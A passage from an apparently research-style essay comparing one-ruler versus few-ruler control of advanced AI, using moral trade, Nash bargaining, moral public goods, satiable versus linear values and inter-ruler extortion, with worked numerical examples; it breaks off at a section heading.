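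Screening partners for trustworthiness also doesn't screen them for kindness, because members of a junta can be scrupulously loyal to one another and merciless to everybody else. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* quotes the psychologist Bob Altemeyer as saying that authoritarians move in tight circles of like-minded people and come to think that most of society agrees with them. He was describing people with authoritarian attitudes in general, not rulers, but a leader choosing accomplices has an even stronger motive to pick people who won't object. If a leader has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, and each of four chosen colleagues has a 60 per cent chance of going along, there is about a 4.1 per cent chance that the leader is malevolent and gets a majority of the five to support cruelty. Adding the four colleagues therefore lowers the risk by less than a fifth, even if none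 of them is malevolent.

The strongmen in that study all came to power through elections, so it can't show whether people who seize power together are kinder than those who seize it alone. The case for expecting a group's members to be more cooperative than a lone ruler is weakest when one person picks the others, and strongest when the members start out independent and each could leave, as when rival laboratories and governments negotiate a joint project.

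One optimistic estimate, based on the assumption that secure power improves most people, still gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance that whoever gains control of advanced AI is extremely sadistic or extremely lacking in empathy. If the chance is 1 per cent for each person, a group of five has a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such person and a 0.001 per cent chance of having a majority of such people. At 10 per cent, the figures are 41 per cent and 0.9 per cent.

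On the same optimistic view, a small, cooperative group sharing one AI would be safer than a single ruler, provided the AI left no member anything to gain from a power struggle. If the AI acted on a rough average of their wishes, the decent members would outweigh a horrible one. But an average, unlike a vote, takes account of how strongly people feel, so a member who wanted something cruel strongly enough could still get it. Suppose one ruler values a cruel project at 10 units and each of the other four dislikes it by 3. The total is −2, and the AI refuses. If the other four dislike it by only 2 each, the total is +2 and the project goes ahead, although four of the five would have voted against it.

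## Trade and compromise among a few rulers

When a good ruler is outnumbered, how much they can achieve depends on what the other rulers will trade away. Under rule by one, no other ruler can propose a trade, so nothing makes up for what the sole ruler neglects.

A moral trade is an exchange whose outcome each party judges to be better by its own moral view. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria starts giving 1 per cent of her income to the poor, and in return Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters more to them.

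People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both send the money to Oxfam instead. Similarly, rival rulers who were each paying for propaganda to convert the other's population might agree to spend the money on something they both liked.

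### What rulers could exchange

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects people with different values to have plenty to trade even when technology is very advanced. One ruler might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to keep the most beautiful regions of space untouched. One might care most about our own solar system, while another values a distant galaxy just as much. A ruler who wants to help people alive today needs resources soon, and a patient ruler could give up resources now in exchange for more later. If nobody can tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious ruler could sell their claim to it to one more willing to take the risk.

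Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one faction that needs stars to power simulations of flourishing lives and another that needs planets containing iron and carbon to make steel paperclips. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first faction gets 90 per cent of its value from stars and 10 per cent from planets, and the second gets the reverse. Each would get 50 out of a possible 100 units of value if they split both the stars and the planets equally, but 90 if the first took all the stars and the second took all the planets.

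Sometimes a single use of resources would almost fully satisfy two rulers with different views. Forethought calls such views resource-compatible. For example, a ruler who cares only about bliss and a ruler who cares mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Each ruler might consider this society almost perfect, even if they consider the other's ideal society nearly worthless.

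Rulers whose values look similar can gain less from trading with each other than rulers who seem to have nothing in common. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. No one can worship both gods exclusively, but Annie and Bob could each worship without harming the environment. Similarly, two rulers who both want to fill the galaxies with happy beings but disagree about which kind of mind is happiest might each do better trading with a ruler who wants something else.

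Some choices can't be split between rulers. For example, two rulers who share one AI system might have to pick a single project for it, even though each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Ord suggests that they could draw lots, with odds that make both prefer the lottery to working alone, or that the ruler whose project goes ahead could compensate the other, such as by funding a cause the other supports. Ord expects compensation to work better than a lottery in most cases like this.

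A few kinds of ruler would refuse to compromise. Tomasik describes somebody who thinks that a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable. This person would value half of all matter only a quarter as much as the whole, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. He thinks such people are rare. Sacred values may be a more common obstacle. Offering people money for something sacred tends to make them less willing to give it up, though they may accept another sacred thing in return.

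Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat, and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Contracts, perhaps enforced by AI systems, could help with the first problem. They do little for the second, because a ruler can always pretend to have planned something terrible in order to get concessions for not doing it.

### How fallback positions shape the deal

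Usually many different deals would leave both rulers better off, and they have to settle on one. The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two reasonable bargainers would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two rulers get from the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get without one. At the best deal, any small change that increases one ruler's gain by 1 per cent reduces the other's by 1 per cent.

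Tomasik applies this to a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most wild habitats disappear. The side that controls the first human-level AI gets everything, which it values at 100, and the other side gets 0. If each side has an even chance of winning, each has an expected payoff of 50 from fighting on.

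A compromise can be better for both sides than gambling on total victory, because they care about different animals. The welfarists could remove about 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the ecologists would hardly miss, and keep some of every species. They could also add lifelike robots that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory, so each side would get about 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

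To work out an exact deal, he assumes that if the welfarists get *A*, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *A*²/100. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning the contest, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. The table compares this result with those for two other disagreement points, using the same curve and treating each side as one ruler.

| What happens without a deal | Welfarist without a deal | Ecologist without a deal | Welfarist with a deal | Ecologist with a deal |
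|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 50 | 50 | 61 | 63 |
| Ecologist is four times as likely to win | 20 | 80 | 33 | 89 |
| Failure hurts only the ecologist | 50 | 20 | 71 | 50 |

When the balance of power moves from 50–50 to 20–80, the welfarist loses nearly half of what they would have got, although both rulers still gain from trading. In the last row, the welfarist's fallback is the same as in the first row, but the ecologist's is much worse, and this alone gives the welfarist another 10 points. Each ruler therefore has a motive to worsen the other's fallback, which can turn bargaining into extortion.

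Nash's rule is only one way to split the gains. *Gains from trade*, an essay comparing such rules, objects that the product of two people's utilities has no meaning in itself. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the 20–80 case it gives the welfarist 34 and the ecologist 89, so the choice of rule hardly matters there, and the disagreement point matters far more.

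Tomasik's curve can also be used to estimate what a good ruler can achieve when outnumbered. Suppose the welfarist's values are correct, each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of holding them, and all the others are ecologists who bargain as a bloc. Suppose also that each side's fallback matches its share of the rulers. With one good ruler out of five, the future is then worth 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 without a deal. Averaged over all possible groups, the expected value is 0.28 with five rulers, compared with 0.20 with one, and it couldn't exceed 0.33 with any number. This gain is only about half as large as the one in the earlier square-root example.

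With more than two independent rulers, a subgroup can also break away. If three of five would do better by dealing only with one another, they might shut out the other two, one of whom could be the good ruler. Economists have several rules for bargaining among many parties, and these can give different answers.

### The ceiling on deals between two rulers

If two rulers have linear values and equal shares, trade can at most double what each gets. Half of the resources is worth 50 to each ruler, and no deal can give either more than the 100 they would get if every star and planet served their purposes. The swap of stars for planets came close to this limit, giving each ruler 90.

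With more rulers, the largest possible gain from a deal is greater but harder to approach. If five rulers each start with 20, a perfect deal would multiply what each gets by five, but it would require a use of resources that was nearly ideal by five different standards. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a larger example, in which a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly optimal for a hundred value systems. Such a good probably doesn't exist in most cases.

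Two rulers with linear values might not get close to doubling. If each wants the most value per unit of energy and has a very particular idea of what is valuable, a hybrid may be much worse than either ideal. Suppose each ruler thinks the hybrid is 40 per cent as good as their own ideal. Spending all the resources on it gives each ruler 40 per cent of the value they could get from using everything for their own ideal, but splitting the resources equally and pursuing their ideals separately would give each 50 per cent. If the two purposes have nothing in common and use the same materials, there is nothing to gain from combining them, as in Tomasik's example of one side that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples.

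Suppose one ruler in four is good and all the others are rivals with linear values. A single ruler gives an expected value of 0.25, and so do two rulers who can't trade. If a hybrid could satisfy both kinds of ruler perfectly, two rulers would give 0.44. If each found the hybrid only 60 per cent as good as their ideal, two rulers would give 0.29, so the second ruler would add little.

### Goods that every ruler values a little

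Rulers with different private aims may also share a moral aim that none of them cares about enough to pursue alone, and they could make a deal to pursue it together. Such an aim is a moral public good, which is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. An end to poverty in distant countries is one example.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of civilisations, so without a deal nobody creates any civilisations. But if they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilisations, which leaves everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

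Suppose that *N* rulers with linear values split 100 units of resources equally, and that each values a unit spent on the shared good at *m* times a unit spent on their own private good. If they all spend privately, each gets 100/*N*. If they all fund the shared good, each gets 100*m*, because everybody benefits from the whole amount. The deal therefore multiplies what each ruler gets by *mN*, so they gain only if *N* is greater than 1/*m*.

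Five rulers would each need to value the shared good at least a fifth as much as their private goods. If rulers preferred their private goods by a thousand to one, it would take a thousand of them. The table shows how many times better off each ruler would be for several values of *m*.

| Value of the shared good, relative to a private good | 1 ruler | 2 rulers | 5 rulers | 20 rulers | 1,000 rulers | 1 million rulers |
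|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no gain | 1.2 | 3 | 12 | 600 | 600,000 |
| 0.25 | no gain | no gain | 1.25 | 5 | 250 | 250,000 |
| 0.01 | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain | break even | 1,000 |

A handful of rulers would thus fund a shared good only if they were already fairly altruistic, but not quite altruistic enough to fund it alone. Forethought thinks people might plausibly value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and perhaps even a few billion times. If the ratio lies between one and a million, with every order of magnitude equally likely, five rulers would have a 12 per cent chance of gaining from a deal, twenty would have a 22 per cent chance, and a thousand would have a 50 per cent chance. On these assumptions, moving from one ruler to five raises the chance less than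 moving from twenty to a thousand, so the benefit of this mechanism comes mostly from sharing power among many people.

Cooperation among a few rulers also depends on whether they hold equal power and which of them share the moral aim. If only three of the five care about the good, cooperation among those three requires *m* to be at least a third. If one ruler holds 60 per cent of the resources, they would contribute everything only if *m* were at least 0.6, though they might agree to contribute less. A dominant ruler can therefore weaken this kind of cooperation by holding back resources, even without voting against it.

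The calculation assumes that people spend more on moral aims when each dollar achieves more. Forethought notes that today they often don't: people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely shift much of their spending to charity. If rulers likewise devoted a fixed fraction of their wealth to moral aims whatever the return, neither coordination nor the number of rulers would change how much those aims received. The result could also change if private desires can be satisfied, because a sole ruler might soon run out of private things to buy.

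Forethought adds that the number of rulers would matter less if rulers treated their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe would do, because even a sole ruler might then fund shared goods.

### Free-riding among a few and among many

Each ruler would like the others to pay for a shared good. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two possible failures: nobody produces the good, or some people produce too little of it while others benefit without paying.

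Suppose five rulers hold 20 units each, and each unit contributed to a shared good is worth 0.3 units to every ruler. If all of them contribute everything, each gets 30. If one keeps their 20 units, that ruler gets 44, made up of the 20 they kept and 24 from the shared good. The other four get 24 each, which is still better than the 20 they would get with no deal, so they might carry on. If a second ruler stops contributing, the remaining three get only 18 each and should give up. Every ruler therefore wants to be the only one who doesn't contribute, but the deal fails if two of them try.

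If *m* is 0.22 instead, nobody can free-ride. Each of the five gets 22 when they all contribute, but four contributors would get only 17.6 each, so the deal fails if one ruler refuses. A ruler might still threaten to refuse in order to get better terms.

A handful of rulers should find it easier to reach such an agreement than a large population would. One option is a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs, so nobody can benefit by refusing. However, a single mistake or stubborn refusal is enough to stop it. If each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing, five rulers will all sign 95 per cent of the time, twenty will all sign 82 per cent of the time, and a thousand people will all sign about once in 23,000 attempts.

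A contract that needs only 90 per cent of people to sign can still take effect if some refuse, but it again tempts people to let others pay. Forethought modelled a thousand people who value the shared good at 1 per cent of a private good and found that such a contract would succeed only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the good at 0.001 per cent, it would almost never succeed, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them.

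Five rulers can also watch one another. Forethought quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who observed that public pressure can be enough to support private charity in small communities, but that this is much harder in large, impersonal ones. Advanced technology might weaken that pressure. A ruler who expected the others to propose a deal could alter their own mind to stop caring about the good it would fund, and then honestly decline to pay. In the first example, this would work for one ruler because the other four would still fund the good, but if two rulers did it, nobody would fund anything.

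Large populations usually solve the problem by taxing everyone. Forethought thinks this is still the best approach and recommends spreading power widely under a government that can collect taxes. A few rulers might be able to do without taxes, but they also have much less to gain from cooperating, and if *m* is a thousandth, being good at making deals doesn't help them.

### Views and people without a seat

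The main objection to relying on trade is that, if good rulers are rare, a small group will probably include nobody who would bargain for the correct moral view. Its members could trade to give one another nearly everything they wanted and still neglect what mattered most.

Ord accepts that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people trading. He still thinks it is unlikely to make the world worse overall, partly because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth and partly because people of all views could take part. With only five rulers, not all views would be represented, and the rulers' views would be less likely to cluster near the truth, since five people who took power together may share the same moral mistake.

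Moral public goods are a partial answer because no ruler has to be devoted to them. Five rulers who all cared moderately about the right thing could fund it together, even if each cared more about something else. But they might also fund a shared aim that is worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and turning huge regions of space into nature reserves as examples.

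A smaller group might also prefer a narrower cause. Suppose three of the five rulers come from the same country and value each unit spent on a national project at 0.5, while all five value each unit spent on a project for all of humanity at 0.25. If the three spend their combined 60 units on the national project, each gets a value of 30. If all five spend their combined 100 units on the project for humanity, each gets 25. The three would fund the national project, and the other two would return to their private aims.

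The Nash formula counts only the gains of those who can accept or reject the deal, so it leaves out everyone who is not a ruler. Tomasik says that compromises reflect power, not an equal say for everyone. Outsiders get only what at least one ruler is willing to give them or obtain for them through trade, so having a second ruler can matter a great deal to them. Suppose one ruler gains 2 units from keeping a province under constant surveillance, and another values its inhabitants' freedom at 10. The second can give the first 5 units' worth of resources to end the surveillance, which would continue if the first ruled alone.

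Trade can also make outsiders worse off. If the first ruler values the inhabitants' freedom at only 2 units, and the second would gain 10 from putting them under surveillance, the second can buy the province and do so. Forethought's case for hope is that treating others kindly often requires giving up little. Most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds, for example, but if protecting them took few resources, a minority who did care could provide those resources. The same reasoning applies to human outsiders if at least one ruler cares about them and the others have little objection to protecting them.

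Ord also warns that paying people to stop doing harm can encourage them to start. Somebody who thinks animals don't matter might take up eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to give it up. A ruler who saw a colleague buying prisoners' freedom would have a similar reason to take more prisoners. Ord expects buyers to stop making offers if they decide the offers do more harm than good. That would limit the damage, but nobody would then buy the remaining prisoners' freedom.

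## Rulers who are easily satisfied and rulers who want every resource

Suppose five rulers have divided the reachable universe equally. Four want a flourishing Milky Way and hardly care what happens beyond it, while the fifth wants all the other galaxies. According to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, people could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so each ruler starts with a fifth of the Milky Way and about 4 billion galaxies elsewhere. The fifth ruler trades its share of the Milky Way for the other four's 16 billion distant galaxies, which they would hardly have used.

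After the trade, the four have all of the galaxy they care about, and the fifth has gone from 20 per cent of the universe to nearly all of it. Everybody is better off by their own standards. But one person now decides what happens almost everywhere, and the trade would have happened whether that person wanted to fill the galaxies with happy societies or with statues of themselves.

### Who decides what happens far away

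Beyond the Milky Way, these five rulers produce much the same future as the fifth, who has linear values, would alone. Adding forty rulers who only wanted a pleasant home galaxy would change almost nothing there, but another ruler with linear values and aims incompatible with the fifth's would take about half of the distant galaxies. If a single satiable ruler controlled everything, the Milky Way might flourish while the other galaxies stayed empty.

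Suppose each ruler independently has a 20 per cent chance of having linear values. There is then an 80 per cent chance that a single ruler leaves the distant galaxies empty. In a group of five, there is a 33 per cent chance that nobody has linear values, a 41 per cent chance that exactly one ruler does and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Going from one ruler to five therefore raises the chance that somebody uses the distant galaxies from 20 to 67 per cent, but it doesn't make whoever uses them any more likely to use them well.

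The number of rulers matters much less if linear values are common. If 80 per cent of potential rulers have them, the chance that somebody wants the distant galaxies is 80 per cent with one ruler and can rise by only 20 points with more. A group of five would contain four such people on average, all bidding for the same galaxies. When Forethought modelled bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers, it concluded that a few devoted good people would add little once more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals. That is true of a large population, which would contain many rivals, but if a tenth of potential rulers were rivals, a group of five would have a 59 per cent chance of containing none.

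Satiable rulers could also do some good by attaching conditions to what they sell. A ruler who has no use for 4 billion galaxies loses little by insisting that the buyer never torture anyone there, and could leave the galaxies empty if the buyer refused. A lone ruler with linear values faces no such conditions. But satiable rulers might not bother to set them, since they sell for little because they don't much care what happens there.

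The timing of a deal also matters. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people who bargained today might get most of what they wanted from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and their remaining wants might be linear, meaning that they would value each additional resource as much as the last. Those wants would be much harder to satisfy. A ruler who wants the distant galaxies should therefore try to buy them early.

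### When private wants run out

A ruler who wants nothing for themselves from distant galaxies might still care slightly about something good that could exist there. When all values are linear in resources, *N* rulers will spend resources on such a shared good only if each values it at least 1/*N* as much as a private good. If private wants can be fully satisfied, even a selfish lone ruler may spend resources on it.

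Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* compares several kinds of satiable wants. In one version, spending *x* on private wants is worth √*x* to a ruler, and each unit that anybody spends on the shared good is worth *m*. One more unit of private spending is worth about 1/(2√*x*), which shrinks as *x* grows. A lone ruler keeps spending privately until this falls to *m*, which happens at

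*x* = 1/(4*m*²)

Everything left over goes to the shared good. If *N* rulers don't coordinate, each stops at the same point as a lone ruler would, so together they spend *N* times as much on themselves. If they coordinate, every unit that one ruler contributes brings in *N* units in total and is worth *Nm* to that ruler. Each ruler then stops at 1/(4*N*²*m*²), so together they spend 1/(4*Nm*²) on themselves, one *N*th of what a lone ruler would spend.

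The table applies this reasoning to a world with 100 units of resources and shows how many go to the shared good. To make the rows comparable, each uses a weight on the shared good that leads a lone ruler to spend 10 units on private wants.

| Private wants | One ruler | Five rulers, no coordination | Five rulers, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth √*x* | 90 | 50 | 98 |
| Worth ln(*x* + 1), which flattens faster | 90 | 50 | 94 |
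| Stop completely at 10 units each | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Take a tenth of any budget | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Five coordinated rulers do only a few units better than a lone ruler in the first two rows, because the lone ruler already gives away most of the resources. Without coordination, the five do much worse than the lone ruler because they have five sets of private wants to satisfy.

In the third row, coordination doesn't help. Each ruler wants exactly 10 units and values those more than anything a deal could offer, so five rulers use 50 units and ten would use all 100. This assumes that each ruler values a unit of the shared good less than a fifth as much as a private unit. If they valued it more than that, the coordinated five would spend all 100 units on the shared good, including the 50 they wanted for themselves.

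The last row matches how people mostly give to charity now. Forethought suggests this could arise if a person's selfish and moral sides bargain with each other and both get diminishing returns of the same form, because the person would then split any budget in the same proportions. If the moral side's returns are instead linear and the selfish side's are logarithmic, the moral side's share grows with wealth, and one ruler with everything would give away more than five rulers would combined if each had a fifth.

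Forethought also considers the reverse case, in which rulers' desire for the shared good can be satisfied but their private wants can't. Five uncoordinated rulers then spend the same total amount on the shared good as one ruler would. If the good's value grows with the square root of spending, five coordinated rulers spend up to 25 times as much. But Forethought finds these preferences less plausible.

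All of these differences are too small to matter much if rulers want little for themselves. A ruler who needed 10 per cent of the reachable universe to be content would be very unusual. If each ruler wanted one galaxy, five rulers would use five galaxies out of 20 billion and a lone ruler would use one.

Adding a private want that can never be satisfied changes the outcome much more. Forethought gives an example with $100 trillion of wealth and 10 billion people, who want basic comforts, simulations of themselves and a shared good. The want for comforts can be satisfied, but the value of the other two grows in proportion to spending, and each person values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. A dictator with these values would spend $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations. Five coordinated rulers would spend $2,000 on comforts and the rest on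 simulations, because sharing the good among five people makes it only five times as valuable to the group, far less than the 5 billion times needed to match simulations. All 10 billion people acting together would spend $100 each on comforts and the remaining $99 trillion on the shared good.

So a ruler's wants that can be fully satisfied may matter less than what the ruler still wants after that. With a lone ruler, nothing ensures that other people value this remaining goal, which might be human flourishing or might be a monument.

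### Whether rulers' values will stay satiable

Most people today want things that a tiny fraction of the universe could supply, and would find it odd to care how a galaxy they will never see is used. If rulers are similar, most will be easily satisfied. Forethought finds it somewhat plausible that such preferences will remain the norm. It also thinks people might want more resources if they reflected on their values, or if technology let them benefit personally from enormous resources.

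Wealth is the main reason to doubt that rulers will stay satiable. Forethought expects decision-makers to be millions or even billions of times richer after AI has transformed the economy than people are now. Somebody that rich quickly satisfies every want that can be satisfied, then spends nearly everything on the want that is slowest to satiate. Even a weak linear want produces this result, as in the example of the dictator's $400.

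The outcome could be very good if a ruler's altruistic wants were the last to satiate. People usually tire of luxuries sooner than they run out of others to help, so a mostly selfish ruler with a slight wish to do good might end up giving away almost everything. But some selfish wants might not satiate either. A ruler might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, want as many copies of themselves as possible, or collect galaxies just to own them.

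Forethought uses billionaires as evidence. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people generous, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would eventually do with the money. A billionaire who reinvests most of their income may want control of a company or intend to give the money away later, and neither motive shows a desire for unlimited consumption.

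Some wants can be satisfied only when nobody else is competing, so sharing power could make rulers who would have been easily satisfied want every resource. Forethought gives the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. A lone ruler could satisfy that wish with one installation, or none. Five rulers with the same wish could keep building until they ran out of galaxies, unless they agreed to stop.

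Philosophical arguments could also lead rulers who care about the good to adopt linear values. One is that the value of helping people here shouldn't depend on how many happy people lived long ago or live in remote galaxies. Forethought notes that, given some standard technical assumptions, only views that are linear in the number of people at a given level of wellbeing satisfy this condition. Another is that even if each addition counts for less as the universe gets better, the universe may already contain so much value that anything humans add is a small change, and over a small enough range the value of additions is almost linear. These arguments would not persuade a ruler who wanted only a pleasant life.

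Even if most rulers began with satiable values, rulers with linear values might end up with most of the resources. People who care about the distant future have more reason to save, and savings grow. Rulers with linear values can also gain by taking on risks that satiable rulers want to avoid. Suppose a satiable ruler would trade 100 distant galaxies, each with an even chance of already belonging to aliens, for one nearby galaxy that is certainly free. A ruler with linear values who accepts the trade gives up one galaxy and gets, on average, 50 unclaimed ones.

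Risk-taking is a less reliable route to dominance in a small group than in a large one. A ruler with linear values who holds a fifth of the universe should accept an even chance of tripling that share or losing all of it, since the average result is 30 per cent of the universe. If thousands of people took separate bets like this, their combined wealth would almost certainly grow, but if only one of five rulers has linear values, half the time the bet leaves nobody with linear values in power. Saving takes time, so patient people never get the chance to pull ahead if the rulers divide up the universe early and permanently.

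Nobody knows what fraction of rulers would end up with some linear want, but 20 per cent seems low if a faint one is enough and rulers live for a very long time. If the fraction is higher, it matters less whether there are five rulers or one, and more what their linear wants are. Early deals have the opposite effect, because a ruler who signed away the distant galaxies while indifferent to them couldn't reclaim them after coming to want them.

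### What a satisfied ruler's future is worth

If easily satisfied rulers built a wonderful civilisation in the Milky Way and left the rest of the universe alone, some moral views would count this as nearly the best possible future, and others would count it as barely better than extinction.

If the correct moral view is linear, an ideal society filling the Milky Way is worth about one 20-billionth of the best achievable future. Forethought points out that, on such a view, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in our own solar system. The best experiences may also be so much better than ordinary good ones that a universe full of free, happy people would still miss most of the possible value. If so, even an easily satisfied ruler who filled the spare galaxies with pleasant societies might achieve only a small fraction of what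 was possible.

Many people would take that as a reason to think value has an upper limit, which a good enough future in one galaxy could come close to. Forethought argues that most views with a limit are still hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value is again roughly linear. An easily satisfied ruler does well only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to reach.

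Even then, a lot depends on how the view combines good and bad things. One method is to total the good and the bad separately, apply a limit to each, and then compare them. Suppose one flourishing solar system gets halfway to the limit for good, and one solar system's worth of suffering gets halfway to the limit for bad. That much suffering then cancels half of the achievable value, however much good exists elsewhere. The Milky Way has over 100 billion stars, so a civilisation spread across it could lose half its value if even one part in 100 billion went badly wrong. A satiable ruler might therefore do better on this view by staying small.

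The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. This is the most favourable view for easily satisfied rulers, because a utopia with some flaws can still be close to the limit. Forethought illustrates such a view by giving a common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 out of 1. It also thinks the view has odd consequences. If a million galaxies of misery exactly offset a million galaxies of happiness, the total is no better than extinction, but adding one utopia around a single star would make the future excellent. And because the view counts only the difference humanity makes, it can favour an option that lowers the chance that the universe as a whole reaches any given level of goodness.

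Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, is a newer proposal that also limits value, but for a different reason. It starts from the idea that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one in which everybody is a copy of the same excellent person. On this view, each additional near-copy of an experience adds less value than the last, and coming close to the limit would probably take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. A satiable ruler who wanted an ordinary human civilisation would presumably fall far short, as would a ruler who filled 20 billion galaxies with copies of themselves, despite using billions of times more resources. Bodhisattvas would do well because they want diverse societies, and several rulers with different ideas of a good life might together create more variety than one would.

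Somebody unsure which view is right could average them. Equal confidence in a linear view and two views that value a common-sense utopia at 0.8 gives that utopia an average value of about 0.53. This method treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view, which Forethought considers implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. This way of averaging implies that the discovery should have made people give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight. The methods Forethought prefers give the linear view more weight when comparing good futures, and so place a lower value on rule by people who are easily satisfied.

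The table compares sets of rulers on the linear view and on the most forgiving view with a limit. It assumes that rulers with wrong aims do nothing valuable or harmful with their resources, and that satiable rulers, if there are any, keep the Milky Way.

| Rulers | Linear view | Forgiving view with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| One satiable ruler | almost 0 | 0.8 |
| One linear ruler with the right aims | 1 | 1 |
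| One linear ruler with wrong aims | 0 | 0 |
| Two linear rulers, one with the right aims | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Four satiable rulers and one linear ruler with the right aims | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Four satiable rulers and one linear ruler with wrong aims | almost 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose a fifth of potential rulers have linear values and half of those have the right aims. On the linear view, the expected value is then 0.10 with one ruler and 0.34 with five, the same as in the earlier auction model. On the forgiving view, it is 0.74 with one ruler and 0.88 with five. The gain from having five rulers on the linear view comes entirely from the greater chance that somebody puts the distant galaxies to good use. On the forgiving view, part of the gain comes from protecting the Milky Way. A lone ruler with linear values might use that galaxy too, but among five rulers there is almost always somebody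 who wants to preserve it.

The comparison can reverse if wrong aims are harmful, even if no ruler is a sadist. Forethought mentions that self-interested people might create digital servants with bad lives because they found them useful, and a ruler with linear values could do so across billions of galaxies. Suppose that filling the distant galaxies with such lives makes the future as bad as the best one is good, so that it is worth −1, and that every linear ruler with wrong aims would do it. Under the forgiving view, the future is then worth 0.64 with one ruler and only 0.26 with five. A lone satiable ruler would leave those galaxies empty, but a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including someone who would fill them with such lives.

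On the forgiving view, five rulers do worse than one if more than about one in 40 potential rulers would cause harm on this scale. On the linear view, harmful and good rulers cancel out in this example, so the expected value is zero for any number of rulers. Both results assume that the easily satisfied rulers sell without conditions. If four of the five refused to sell to anyone who would create miserable lives, a harmful fifth ruler would keep only their original fifth of the galaxies. On the forgiving view, the harm done there could still outweigh everything good in the Milky Way, so the four would also need some way to control what the fifth ruler did with that share.

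## Threats and extortion between rulers

A ruler who takes no pleasure in suffering may still threaten to cause it if another ruler would give up resources to prevent it. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

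Unlike extortion, a trade leaves both sides glad to have met. Being known to accept trades attracts good offers, but people also attract more threats if they are known to pay extorters. The distinction between trade and extortion isn't always clear. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a legitimate threat. A ruler who stops sending a neighbour free medicine until the neighbour pays may be extorting them, or may have found that the medicine costs too much to give away.

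Under rule by one, nobody else has enough power to threaten the ruler, and the ruler can take what other people have without bargaining. Extortion between rulers is therefore a drawback only of shared rule.

### More rulers, more possible threats

Each of *N* rulers could threaten each of the other *N* − 1, so there are *N*(*N* − 1) possible pairs of threatener and target. That makes 2 pairs with two rulers, 20 with five and 380 with twenty. If each pair independently had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a threat being carried out, the chance of this happening at least once would be 4 per cent with two rulers, 33 per cent with five and over 99.9 per cent with twenty.

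The damage grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because each ruler has less to do damage with. Suppose that each pair has a probability *q* of ending in an executed threat, and that carrying it out uses a fraction *f* of the threatener's equal share of the world. The expected fraction of the world's resources that goes to executed threats is then

*N*(*N* − 1) × *q* × *f* / *N* = (*N* − 1)*qf*

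Five rulers waste four times as much as two, although they form ten times as many pairs.

Rulers who jointly control one AI system have fewer ways to threaten one another than rivals with separate systems, because the AI would carry out a threat only if enough of them approved. Under a unanimity rule, however, any ruler could threaten to veto decisions.

Adding a ruler with good values can also give the others something new to threaten. Nobody gains by threatening to harm animals if no ruler cares about them. But a ruler who does care, and who might have bargained for their protection, could instead give somebody a reason to mistreat them.

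### What threats cost

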